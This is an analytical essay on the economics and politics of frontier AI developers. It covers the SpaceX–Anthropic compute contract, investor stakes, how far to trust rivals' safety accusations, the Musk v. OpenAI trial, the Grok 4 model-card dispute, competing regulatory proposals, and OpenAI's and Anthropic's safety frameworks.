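Cape Fear Advisors calculated the June total itself. In September, between those dates, Reuters reported a figure of $84.5 billion from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The contract's value had nearly tripled in about five months.

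The headline total is a poor guide to what either company must do. The agreements could end between early April and late June 2027, depending on exactly when one of them may give notice. If one side left as soon as it could, Anthropic would owe at most about $22 billion for the period from December onwards, which is the full fee for the seven months from December to June.

Musk described an even shorter commitment, writing on X in May that it was "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter". Barchart treats this as contradicting the prospectus, which gives an initial period of three months. But the two accounts agree if Musk mistakenly counted the notice twice, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. Either way, SpaceX was selling its shares partly on the basis of a contract that might last only half a year.

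Musk also wrote that SpaceX had requested the short term. When staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, asked whether SpaceX should make the contracts public, the company replied that it did not have to because its business was not substantially dependent on them. SpaceX said that if Anthropic left, it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

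If SpaceX can replace Anthropic at the same price, as it claimed, it would lose almost nothing by offending Anthropic, and the contract gives Musk no reason to be polite. But SpaceX had an interest in making that claim because it wanted to keep the contracts private. Anthropic has also become harder to replace as the contract has grown. The unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5%, or about $5 billion, in the third. At $3.1 billion a month, its share would be about half if SpaceX's other revenue didn't change. Few companies could take on payments of that size on 90 days' notice.

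That $5 billion was also about six times what SpaceX's whole AI business had earned in the first quarter. For now, SpaceX takes in far more money when Anthropic's customers use Claude than when its own customers use Grok. But much of the value shareholders put on SpaceX depends on what its AI business might earn in future, and that depends partly on beating Anthropic.

Anthropic depends on SpaceX in turn. Infobae reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter, and at the full rate SpaceX's fee alone would be $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic warned investors that it faces a serious risk if it cannot get enough computing power. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to find a replacement in a market where capacity is scarce. SpaceX told its investors that the arrangement lets it take back the capacity for its own projects if needed.

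According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, which circulated on X on 11 November, the contract would not run beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither company had announced a cancellation by mid-November. Anthropic is arranging to lease chips directly and house them in data centres that others run for it, which would make it easier to leave the contract.

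### A condition about harming humanity

When the deal became public, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. A binding clause of that kind would be unusual because it would let one frontier developer cut off some of another's computing power on safety grounds.

SpaceX's summary of the terms in its prospectus contains no such condition. Neither does the passage in which Anthropic sets out the price and the right to leave. SpaceX did not attach the contracts to its prospectus, so they could contain a clause that investors have not seen. Such a condition would make little practical difference after March 2027, because from then on SpaceX can end both agreements without giving a reason.

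SpaceX's right to end the contract could still restrain Anthropic, if Anthropic feared losing the capacity after a serious accident. But if SpaceX used that right, outsiders would find it hard to tell why. Cutting off Anthropic would weaken a competitor and free hundreds of thousands of chips for Grok, so SpaceX would have a commercial motive even if its safety concern were real. SpaceX would also lose perhaps half its revenue, so it is less likely to cancel on a pretext while the contract remains so valuable.

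Other developers have cut off customers over a change of ownership. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI, at a valuation of $60 billion, and it later agreed to do so. OpenAI announced in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. In June 2025, Anthropic had cut most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a similar company, after reports that OpenAI would buy it. Neither decision needed a safety reason, since the developers did not want to supply a competitor's new subsidiary.

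### Why Musk changed his mind about Anthropic

On 12 February, ten days after the xAI merger took effect, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. Musk replied on X that Claude was biased against white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, IBTimes UK reports, and called this bias misanthropic and evil. By early May he had met senior people at Anthropic and said that he "was impressed".

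Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* gives a commercial explanation for the deal. Colossus 1 had more capacity than Grok's users needed, according to Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook. SpaceX was about to sell shares and, without the deal, might have had to report a loss of billions of dollars on unused chips. The Information had reported that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, although it was unclear how much of this was due to low demand. The deal also strengthened Anthropic, the main competitor of OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time.

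The other explanation is that Musk learned something from spending time with the people who run Anthropic. A meeting can show whether someone has thought seriously about a problem, and Musk might judge this well after decades of hiring engineers. The timing doesn't count against this explanation, because a supplier would normally meet such a large customer before signing.

However, what he learned does not address his complaint in February, which was about how Claude treats different groups of people. His praise in May was for the company's staff. He could have been right both times, and he gave no sign of having tested Claude again in between. Someone who had changed his mind because of new evidence would ordinarily say what had happened to the original problem.

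Neither explanation fully fits later events. If payments alone determined what Musk said, he should have become friendlier as the contract grew. He conceded in July that Anthropic was ahead and backed Amodei's essay in September, but by November, with the monthly fee heading for $3.1 billion, he was making fun of Anthropic. This carried little commercial risk, since Anthropic could not give notice until January and needed the chips.

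The commercial explanation better accounts for when Musk changed his tone. A seller about to sign a contract worth $1.25 billion a month will tend to praise the buyer whatever he thinks of it, so Musk's praise in May is weak evidence that Anthropic is careful. His attack in February is also weak evidence about Anthropic, because he had just put all of Grok inside SpaceX and was criticising Grok's competitor on the day it announced a very large investment.

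### Who holds shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. After OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%. Later share sales have probably reduced both stakes. El País' *SpaceX, OpenAI y Anthropic preparan para 2026 las mayores OPV* (2025) names the Japanese investor SoftBank as another leading shareholder.

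Anthropic's main corporate investors are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion, though it had not yet paid all of it. In November 2025, Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. *Tech M&A Had a Decent Year* (Renbarger and Weber, 2025) gives Anthropic's reported value after those two deals as $350 billion, so Microsoft would have bought at most about 1.4% of the company and Nvidia about 2.9%, much less than Google's 13.7%.

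The size of an investor's stake does not show what the investor can do with it. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors received shares and rights to some of the developers' revenue. Some also obtained a right to be consulted on certain decisions, a degree of control, or exclusive arrangements. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investors' own cloud computing services, and the investors could get sensitive technical and business information about the developers.

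The report's main concern was that such terms could make it hard for a developer to change suppliers, or give the investor knowledge that other companies lacked. But sharing information can also help competitors hold back together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that keep pace with safety, the agreement fails if one can speed up in secret for too long. An investor that is also a competitor and knows how much computing power the developer is using might notice it speeding up long before the public does. It is unknown whether Google or Microsoft has ever used its position this way.

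Formal control has weakened since then, or turned out to be weaker than one would expect from the size of the investments. Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. In the October 2025 reorganisation, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's new computing power, but its supply contract grew, with OpenAI promising to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

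Anthropic went further in separating financial stakes from voting power. Its strategic partners are the main holders of a class of shares with no general voting rights, so neither Amazon nor Google could vote to make Anthropic release a model sooner. These shares normally become voting shares only when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions through a single share that pays them nothing. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board, although Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

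SpaceX and Anthropic therefore both have leaders who can ignore their shareholders, and the case for trusting either company depends on what its leaders want. But Anthropic's trust can elect only most of the company's directors, while Musk can elect all of SpaceX's.

A supplier can put pressure on a customer even if it has no votes in that company. The economists Hunold and Schluetter study companies that own part of a customer or supplier. If such an owner can influence the other company, formally or informally, the other company starts to act as if it had a financial interest in the owner. In the case of Amazon and Anthropic, this would mean that Anthropic bought more computing power than it needed because the purchases benefited Amazon. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has done this, and its need for computing power in 2026 was enough to explain the contracts.

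The contracts can discourage a developer from slowing down even without such influence. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are mostly impossible to cancel unless the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and that Anthropic must pay even for capacity it does not use. A developer that slows down under such terms still owes the same amount. It can use the spare capacity to serve customers, but if there aren't enough of them, it pays for idle chips.

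A fixed bill gives a company an extra reason to hurry only if the company might run out of money without the revenue from its next model. Anthropic is far from that point. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand even before its November share sale. But it can meet its roughly $900 billion of commitments only if its revenue keeps growing. The SpaceX contract is the flexible part of those commitments, because after March 2027 Anthropic could slow its training for a long period and stop paying for the SpaceX capacity three months later.

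El País describes an agreement under which OpenAI could acquire up to 10% of AMD, a chipmaker it buys from, and a promise by Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every frontier developer and has invested in several of them, including xAI before its merger with SpaceX. Nvidia's sales hardly change if one customer takes business from another, but a slowdown by all of them would hurt the company badly.

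### Slower races and quieter critics

The existing stakes are too small to change incentives much. In the earlier example, Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic reduces its gain from the attack from 60 to about 46. Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, would gain about 16 if OpenAI attacked Anthropic successfully, and lose between 1 and 2 through its Anthropic shares. It would need to own more than 16% of Anthropic to prefer that OpenAI not attack.

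The effect on speed is smaller still. In Gan's racing model, a developer that speeds up takes its extra chance of the prize from all its rivals. If the five American developers were level, about a quarter of Google's gain would come from Anthropic, and Google would bear 13.7% of Anthropic's loss through its stake. The stake would therefore reduce Google's reward for racing by about 3%. A stake also gives its owner more to lose in a catastrophe, which would add to this effect, but only slightly at these percentages.

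The investments have probably sped up development more than they have slowed it, because they give developers money and chips they would otherwise lack. Amodei said in May that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for ten. As a result, Anthropic had limited customers' use of Claude. SpaceX's data centres relieved the shortage of computing capacity, and Anthropic's payments helped SpaceX fund Grok, which was losing money. The contract let both developers go faster, but the industry as a whole may have gained less speed than they did, because SpaceX might otherwise have sold the capacity to another developer.

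Researchers have looked for signs that shared ownership softens competition in other industries. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that US air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same large investors owned shares in competing airlines. Other economists have disputed the finding. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, objects that such research is only loosely connected to economic theory, and that nobody has settled how owning shares turns into control over a company. Even if the airline estimate is right, it is based on prices on thousands of routes over many years, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, their ownership links are mostly a few years old, and no one has a comparable measure of how much safety testing each one does.

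It is even harder to find out whether a contract has silenced anybody. In July 2025, TechCrunch reported that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests. An Anthropic researcher who did the same now would be criticising a company that could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power on 90 days' notice. Comparing the number of such criticisms before and after May 2026 would not settle the question, because xAI's testing may also have changed and criticism that people decide not to publish cannot be counted. Musk has continued to mock Anthropic, even though it supplies a third of his company's revenue.

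## What a competitor's claim about safety motives is worth

Musk owns almost half of the company that makes Grok, so he gains if people believe that OpenAI is unsafe. A speaker's interest does not make a claim false, and a document that proves an accusation proves it whoever produces it. Interest matters for the part of a claim that listeners have to take on trust, because an accusation tells them little if the speaker would make it whether or not it was true.

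### How much an accusation should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts a number on this. If A is the event that a rival makes an accusation, then

P(true | A) = P(true) × P(A | true) / [P(true) × P(A | true) + P(false) × P(A | false)].

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer cut its safety tests short. Suppose also that a rival would be 90% likely to accuse the developer if it had and 60% likely if it had not, because the accusation wins customers either way. Hearing the accusation should raise the listener's estimate to only 60%, or 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30).

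Now suppose the developer itself admits to cutting the tests short. The admission is against its interest, so the developer would rarely make it, with a probability of 0.3 if it were true and 0.03 if it were false. The estimate rises from 50% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.015), or 91%. How far the estimate moves depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 10 for the admission and 1.5 for the accusation.

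A listener can learn more from the silence of a rival that is eager to accuse than from its accusations. In the same example, the rival stays silent with a probability of 0.1 if the developer cut its tests short and 0.4 if it did not, so silence lowers the estimated probability that the developer cut them short from 50% to 20%. This inference works only if the rival is free to speak. Since May 2026, Anthropic's staff have had a commercial reason not to criticise SpaceX, so their silence about Grok is now weaker evidence.

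Accusations from several rivals are stronger evidence than an accusation from one only if the rivals judge independently. Three independent accusations would raise the estimate from 50% to 77%. If two of the rivals were repeating the third, the estimate would rise only to 60%, the same as with one accusation.

Listeners may also struggle to tell whether a statement is against the speaker's interest. When Anthropic or OpenAI warns that its own models are dangerous, the company may frighten customers and invite regulation, but it also tells investors that the models are powerful. If a developer had a 30% chance of giving such a warning when it was true and a 20% chance when it was false, the warning would raise a listener's confidence in it from 50% to 60%, no more than the rival's accusation did.

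### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland on 28 April 2026. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. He said its leaders "stole a charity" by turning it into a business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). He also accused them of neglecting safety.

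Musk was the first witness. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he argued the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. When OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe, which would mean that xAI cannot be safe either.

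Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and faces no penalty if it proves false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such talk can still be informative, but less so as the speaker's aims move away from the listener's. Suppose a rival knows how dangerous a developer is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator wants to set rules whose strictness matches the danger. If the rival wants the rules 0.1 stricter than that, it can credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The regulator couldn't trust a more precise report, because the rival would exaggerate a little. If the rival wants the rules at least 0.25 stricter, the regulator learns nothing from its report.

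Musk's opinion that OpenAI could not be safe comes close to that last case. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, far more than a neutral listener would order on his word. He was under oath, but an oath mainly deters false statements of fact, and nobody could prosecute him for an opinion about how profit affects safety.

The oath gave more weight to Musk's testimony about how xAI trains its models. On 30 April, he seemed to admit that xAI "partly" trains them on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles*. The admission was new and embarrassed his company. He also suggested that all AI companies train on competitors' outputs, which would excuse xAI, but Ostrovsky found no indication that the other Western frontier developers do so. The admission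 about xAI is therefore much more credible than the claim about other companies, although Musk made both in the same testimony.

OpenAI said that Musk was suing to help xAI. Savitt told the jury, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor". *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes the general strategy, in which a company can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive, so that they have to charge more or sell less. This can be worthwhile even if the company's own costs rise, as long as its rivals' costs rise more. If a lawsuit costs $50 million and has a 5% chance of setting a rival back in a way worth $10 billion to the company that sues, the expected gain is $500 million, ten times the cost.

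The circumstances fit this explanation. Grok's downloads had fallen by 60% since January, and a company that is behind gains more from slowing the leader. Musk asked that the damages, which press reports put at $134 billion to $150 billion, go to OpenAI's nonprofit and not to him, but xAI would have benefited from a badly weakened competitor whoever received the money. Musk had also taken part in many discussions about creating a for-profit subsidiary before he left OpenAI's board in 2018, as OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy reminded the jury.

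None of this shows that Musk's concern about AI was insincere. He warned the public about AI in 2014, before he helped found any AI company, so those warnings cannot have served OpenAI or xAI. Savitt had an interest too, since OpenAI was paying him to find a selfish motive. His best point was that Musk's worries seemed to grow whenever someone else was in charge.

Musk's reported remarks to employees in August support Savitt. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relays The Information's account of Musk's first meeting with the staff of Cursor, the coding company SpaceX had bought. He reportedly told them that people will inevitably become unable to control AI, and that SpaceX must therefore build it before other companies do. Landymore, who is openly hostile to Musk, objects that it should not matter who builds it first if nobody can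 keep control. The account is second-hand, and executives often tell new staff that they have to win. But the remarks fit poorly with Musk's testimony that profit-seeking companies cannot develop AI safely.

According to Cai and Seetharaman of Reuters, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo attacked Altman's honesty in turn, reminding jurors that several witnesses had questioned his candour or called him a liar and that OpenAI's board had briefly removed him in 2023. Eddy replied that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, while none supported Musk. Witnesses with no stake in xAI are more informative about Altman's honesty than Musk is, although former colleagues can have quarrels of their own. If Altman did mislead his board, that would be a reason to give less weight to his unsupported assurances that OpenAI tested its models properly, though it would not show whether the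 company did.

On 18 May, after about two hours, the jury unanimously found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

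Molo had told the jurors that OpenAI could not win if they disbelieved Altman. OpenAI won because the jury found the lawsuit late, which did not require the jurors to decide whether to believe him. They could have reached that verdict whether or not OpenAI had broken a promise, so it should not change anyone's view of whether OpenAI did. The verdict is also almost no evidence of Musk's motives, because sincere people miss deadlines too, and the time limit on a claim can start when a person should have known of the wrong, even if they did not.

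### The missing safety report for Grok 4

In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic made a criticism of xAI that others could accept without trusting them. xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July without a *model card* or *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this reckless and said it broke with the practice of other major developers. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible.

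Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that his criticism was not about competition. That assurance is very weak evidence, since a critic motivated by competition would say the same thing. His interest hardly mattered, though, because anyone could look for the document. If it had existed, xAI could have embarrassed both critics within minutes by posting a link. Because of that risk, researchers are much less likely to invent a charge like this than one about a company's motives.

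Both critics' employers had reason to be careful about the comparison. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available. Marks acknowledged that the other developers' practices had problems. A critic's own lapses may make the critic a hypocrite, but they don't change the fact that Grok 4 had no safety report.

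The public could check that xAI had published no test results, but not whether it had done any tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. His claim was also self-interested, and at first nobody outside xAI could verify it. On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card with test results on topics such as deception and knowledge useful for biological weapons. The card shows that xAI tested the model at some point, but its publication date does not show whether xAI finished testing before the release.

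xAI may have published the card because of the criticism, or it may have been planning to do so anyway. The company had released a draft of its safety framework in February 2025, and it issued a revised version on the same day as the card. When it launched Grok 4 Fast in September, the model card came out on the same day. The critics therefore got what they had asked for within about two months, whatever the cause. Musk and OpenAI spent about two years in litigation, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

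At the trial, Savitt asked Musk about OpenAI's "safety card", and Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Axios points out that "safety card" is an informal name and that xAI calls its own documents model cards. Musk may only have been puzzled by the term or trying to annoy Savitt. But his answer did not identify any flaw in OpenAI's tests, although OpenAI had published the results of many of them.

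### The calls for rules in November 2026

A developer that calls for regulation makes a claim about its motives that is harder to judge, because the regulation would affect its rivals as well as itself. On 30 November 2026, in the essay that also announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei proposed a law with five parts. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them:

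- Developers would have to assess the risks of models they train and use internally, as well as those they sell.
- Government agencies or authorised outside examiners would test models, with the power to block unacceptable ones.
- Embedded evaluators would check safety controls from inside each company.
- Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.
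- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds if its safeguards had not kept up.

The same day, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence that would require a developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI describes this as a starting point for shared standards, so it is less specific than Amodei's proposal about what the law should require. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had already published plans for regulation by July. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role.

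Altman presented his support for the new limits as going against his own inclinations, writing that they were "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit. That statement alone is weak evidence of his motives, but his record supports it, because he had criticised the 2023 letter that called for a pause. OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. It gives up nothing by making that promise until it is able to build superintelligence and has to decide whether to go ahead.

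David Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that praises him, collects his statements. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate concerns, but said that Anthropic was exaggerating them beyond the evidence because it had an agenda. That October he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he said the testing body that Amodei and Hassabis wanted would be like a "DMV for AI", referring to the American vehicle licensing offices known for queues. He predicted that models would wait so long for approval that China would win.

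By early December, Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, had made his charge more specific. He wrote that Anthropic's lobbyists were asking Congress to regulate every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports that frontier models now take about 10^27, a hundred times as many. Sacks argued that the lower threshold would cover small companies that pose no comparable danger.

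Sacks also has interests at stake. He co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, and he has served an administration that opposes strict rules for AI. By the reasoning he applies to Amodei, listeners should discount what he says about the burden on small companies. But his claim about the threshold, like the claim about Grok 4's missing report, is easy to check, in this case by reading the draft law.

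### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and selfish supporters can both help pass the same regulation. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

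Sacks is in effect accusing Anthropic of being a bootlegger that talks like a Baptist. Some other supporters of strict rules, such as the nonprofits that sued all five American developers in November, have no AI model to sell. A company can also be both a bootlegger and a Baptist, if it sincerely fears the technology and would profit from rules that keep new competitors out. Proving that Anthropic would profit does not show that the fear is unfounded.

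We can't tell a developer's motive from its request for regulation alone. In Gan's model, racing developers would all do better under a common rule, so a developer that cared only about profit would ask for one if it thought the danger was real. A developer that cared about other people would also ask for one, and a developer that saw no danger might do so to burden small competitors.

Critics also read motives into the timing. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. OhmyNews found the second essay suspicious because Google was catching up. If a call for restraint looks selfish both when a company is ahead and when others are gaining on it, the company's position in the race is no evidence of its motives. The proposed rules are better evidence, because some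 would hurt Anthropic more than its smaller rivals and others would hurt the smaller rivals more.

### Who would pay for the rules

| Proposed rule | Cost to its author | Cost to smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: tests and audits, with power to block a model | Delayed or blocked releases; more government power over Anthropic | A heavy fixed cost for companies above the threshold, none below it |
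| Amodei: a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a model to build the next | High, because Anthropic relies on Claude to develop its models | Little or none for companies that do not advance the frontier |
| Amodei: no training past a threshold without matching safeguards | Anthropic reaches each threshold early | Reached later, but possibly harder to pass with a small safety team |
| Amodei: tighter export controls on China | Small | Very high for Chinese developers |
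| OpenAI: capability thresholds tied to safeguards | OpenAI reaches each threshold early, and publishes sensitive figures | Reached later, but possibly harder to pass with a small safety team |

The waiting period is the hardest of these rules to explain as an attack on small companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems. Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. Its researchers could use each model for 106 days before the next one arrives under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, but for only 30 days under a 90-day wait. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model would lose nothing, and developers just behind the leaders would have more time to catch up.

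Testing and audits are different, because much of their cost does not depend on a company's size. If they cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% for a startup with $100 million in revenue. Salop and Scheffman's strategy could then work even though Anthropic would also have to pay. Amodei has himself seen how wasteful such rules can be, and writes in a footnote to his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that if a company gives itself a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort.

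Whether a startup would have to pay depends on the threshold. The June essay calls for mandatory tests above a certain amount of computing power but gives no number. At a rental price of $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and training with 10^27 costs about $1.4 billion. Many more companies can afford the smaller sum, so Sacks's objection is serious if he has described the lobbying correctly.

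But a low threshold would not prove that Anthropic wants to hurt them. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25 operations as its starting point for models that pose systemic risk, and a cautious legislator might choose a low number because training methods keep improving. A law can also protect small companies in simple ways. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks wrote that a startup that fine-tunes a large open-weight model "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime", but a law need not work that way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

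Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, objects for nearly the opposite reason to Sacks. He complains that the rules would apply only to frontier developers, which can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules and keeping new competitors out. Such a law would cost Argil nothing today. It would hurt a company trying to become the sixth American frontier developer, which would have to meet standards that the other five did not face when they were small. Raising the threshold would address Sacks's objection but not Le Pogam's.

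Le Pogam also asks who would oversee the regulators. Amodei's June essay proposes letting regulators block models only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. It also proposes protection against political favouritism. Anthropic has more reason than most companies to worry about favouritism, since the Trump administration declared it a supply chain risk in March. A company whose main aim was profit would take a large risk by asking for that same government to have power over its releases. That request is therefore one of the better pieces of evidence against Sacks's account.

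Two further provisions would go against Anthropic's interests. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a company that followed the new rules could still be held liable in court for harm it caused. States could also pass laws stricter than the federal one. Mowshowitz likewise reads the proposal as a minimum standard that leaves most state law in place. An industry trying to capture its regulator would usually want compliance to protect it from lawsuits and a single weak federal law to replace state laws. But differing state rules also mean more paperwork, which is hardest on small companies, so the provision on state law is less clearly against Anthropic's interests.

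Export controls are the part of Amodei's programme that best fits the bootlegger story. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and do more to prevent *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. These measures would hold back Chinese developers, which compete with Anthropic partly on price, and would cost Anthropic little. Amodei openly intends them to slow Chinese developers, arguing that a larger American lead would give American companies time to be careful. The export controls alone would not oblige those companies to use the extra time for safety.

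OpenAI's proposal would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which the company calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity mainly reflects pretraining, so a developer could make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning without the improvement showing in their scores. The score also depends on the text that the model has to predict. Competitors would therefore be sensible to want someone else to design the test, although OpenAI would use other tests as well and nothing suggests that it chose perplexity to favour itself.

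Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict liability rules take effect in Europe on 9 December. Startups would prefer liability to compulsory testing, though a lawsuit could change their minds. Liability would do less about disasters whose damages exceed what the developer is worth. Amodei's proposal also keeps liability, so legislators do not have to choose between liability and testing.

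Bayes' rule can also combine evidence that points in different directions. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Anthropic mainly fears the technology or mainly wants to burden small rivals. A fearful company might propose the long waiting period with a probability of 0.5, and a company out to burden small rivals with a probability of 0.1. The proposal would then raise the estimate that fear is the main motive from 50% to 83%. If the draft law also contained the 10^25 threshold, which the fearful company might choose with a probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.6, the estimate would fall to 71%. People who chose different numbers could still see which provision they disagreed about.

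Legislators can also believe the warnings without accepting the proposed rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for saying AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. If Congress has these doubts, it can ask people who own no shares in any developer to set the threshold and write the tests.

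## How safety commitments are written, and how they have been kept

Frontier developers wrote most of the safety rules they work under. Two of their frameworks can sound equally strict but require the companies to do very different things, so it helps to ask the same questions of each: what triggers the commitment, what the company must then do, who decides, who may change the text, and what happens if the company breaks the commitment.

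A weak answer to one question can undermine strong answers to the rest. A company might promise to stop training any model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. That promise does little to constrain the company if the chief executive alone judges what the model can do, or may delete the promise just before a release.

### The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and *Critical* if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated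 research.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches High or Critical in one of the three areas | A model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers |
| Required action | At High, sufficient safeguards before release; at Critical, during development as well | Keep up current protections, publish safety goals, and report on risks every three to six months |
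| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy; sometimes the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust too |
| Who may change it | Company leadership, on the safety group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the trust |
| After a breach | Internal investigation and correction | Internal investigation and correction, quarterly reports to the board, possibly a public notice |

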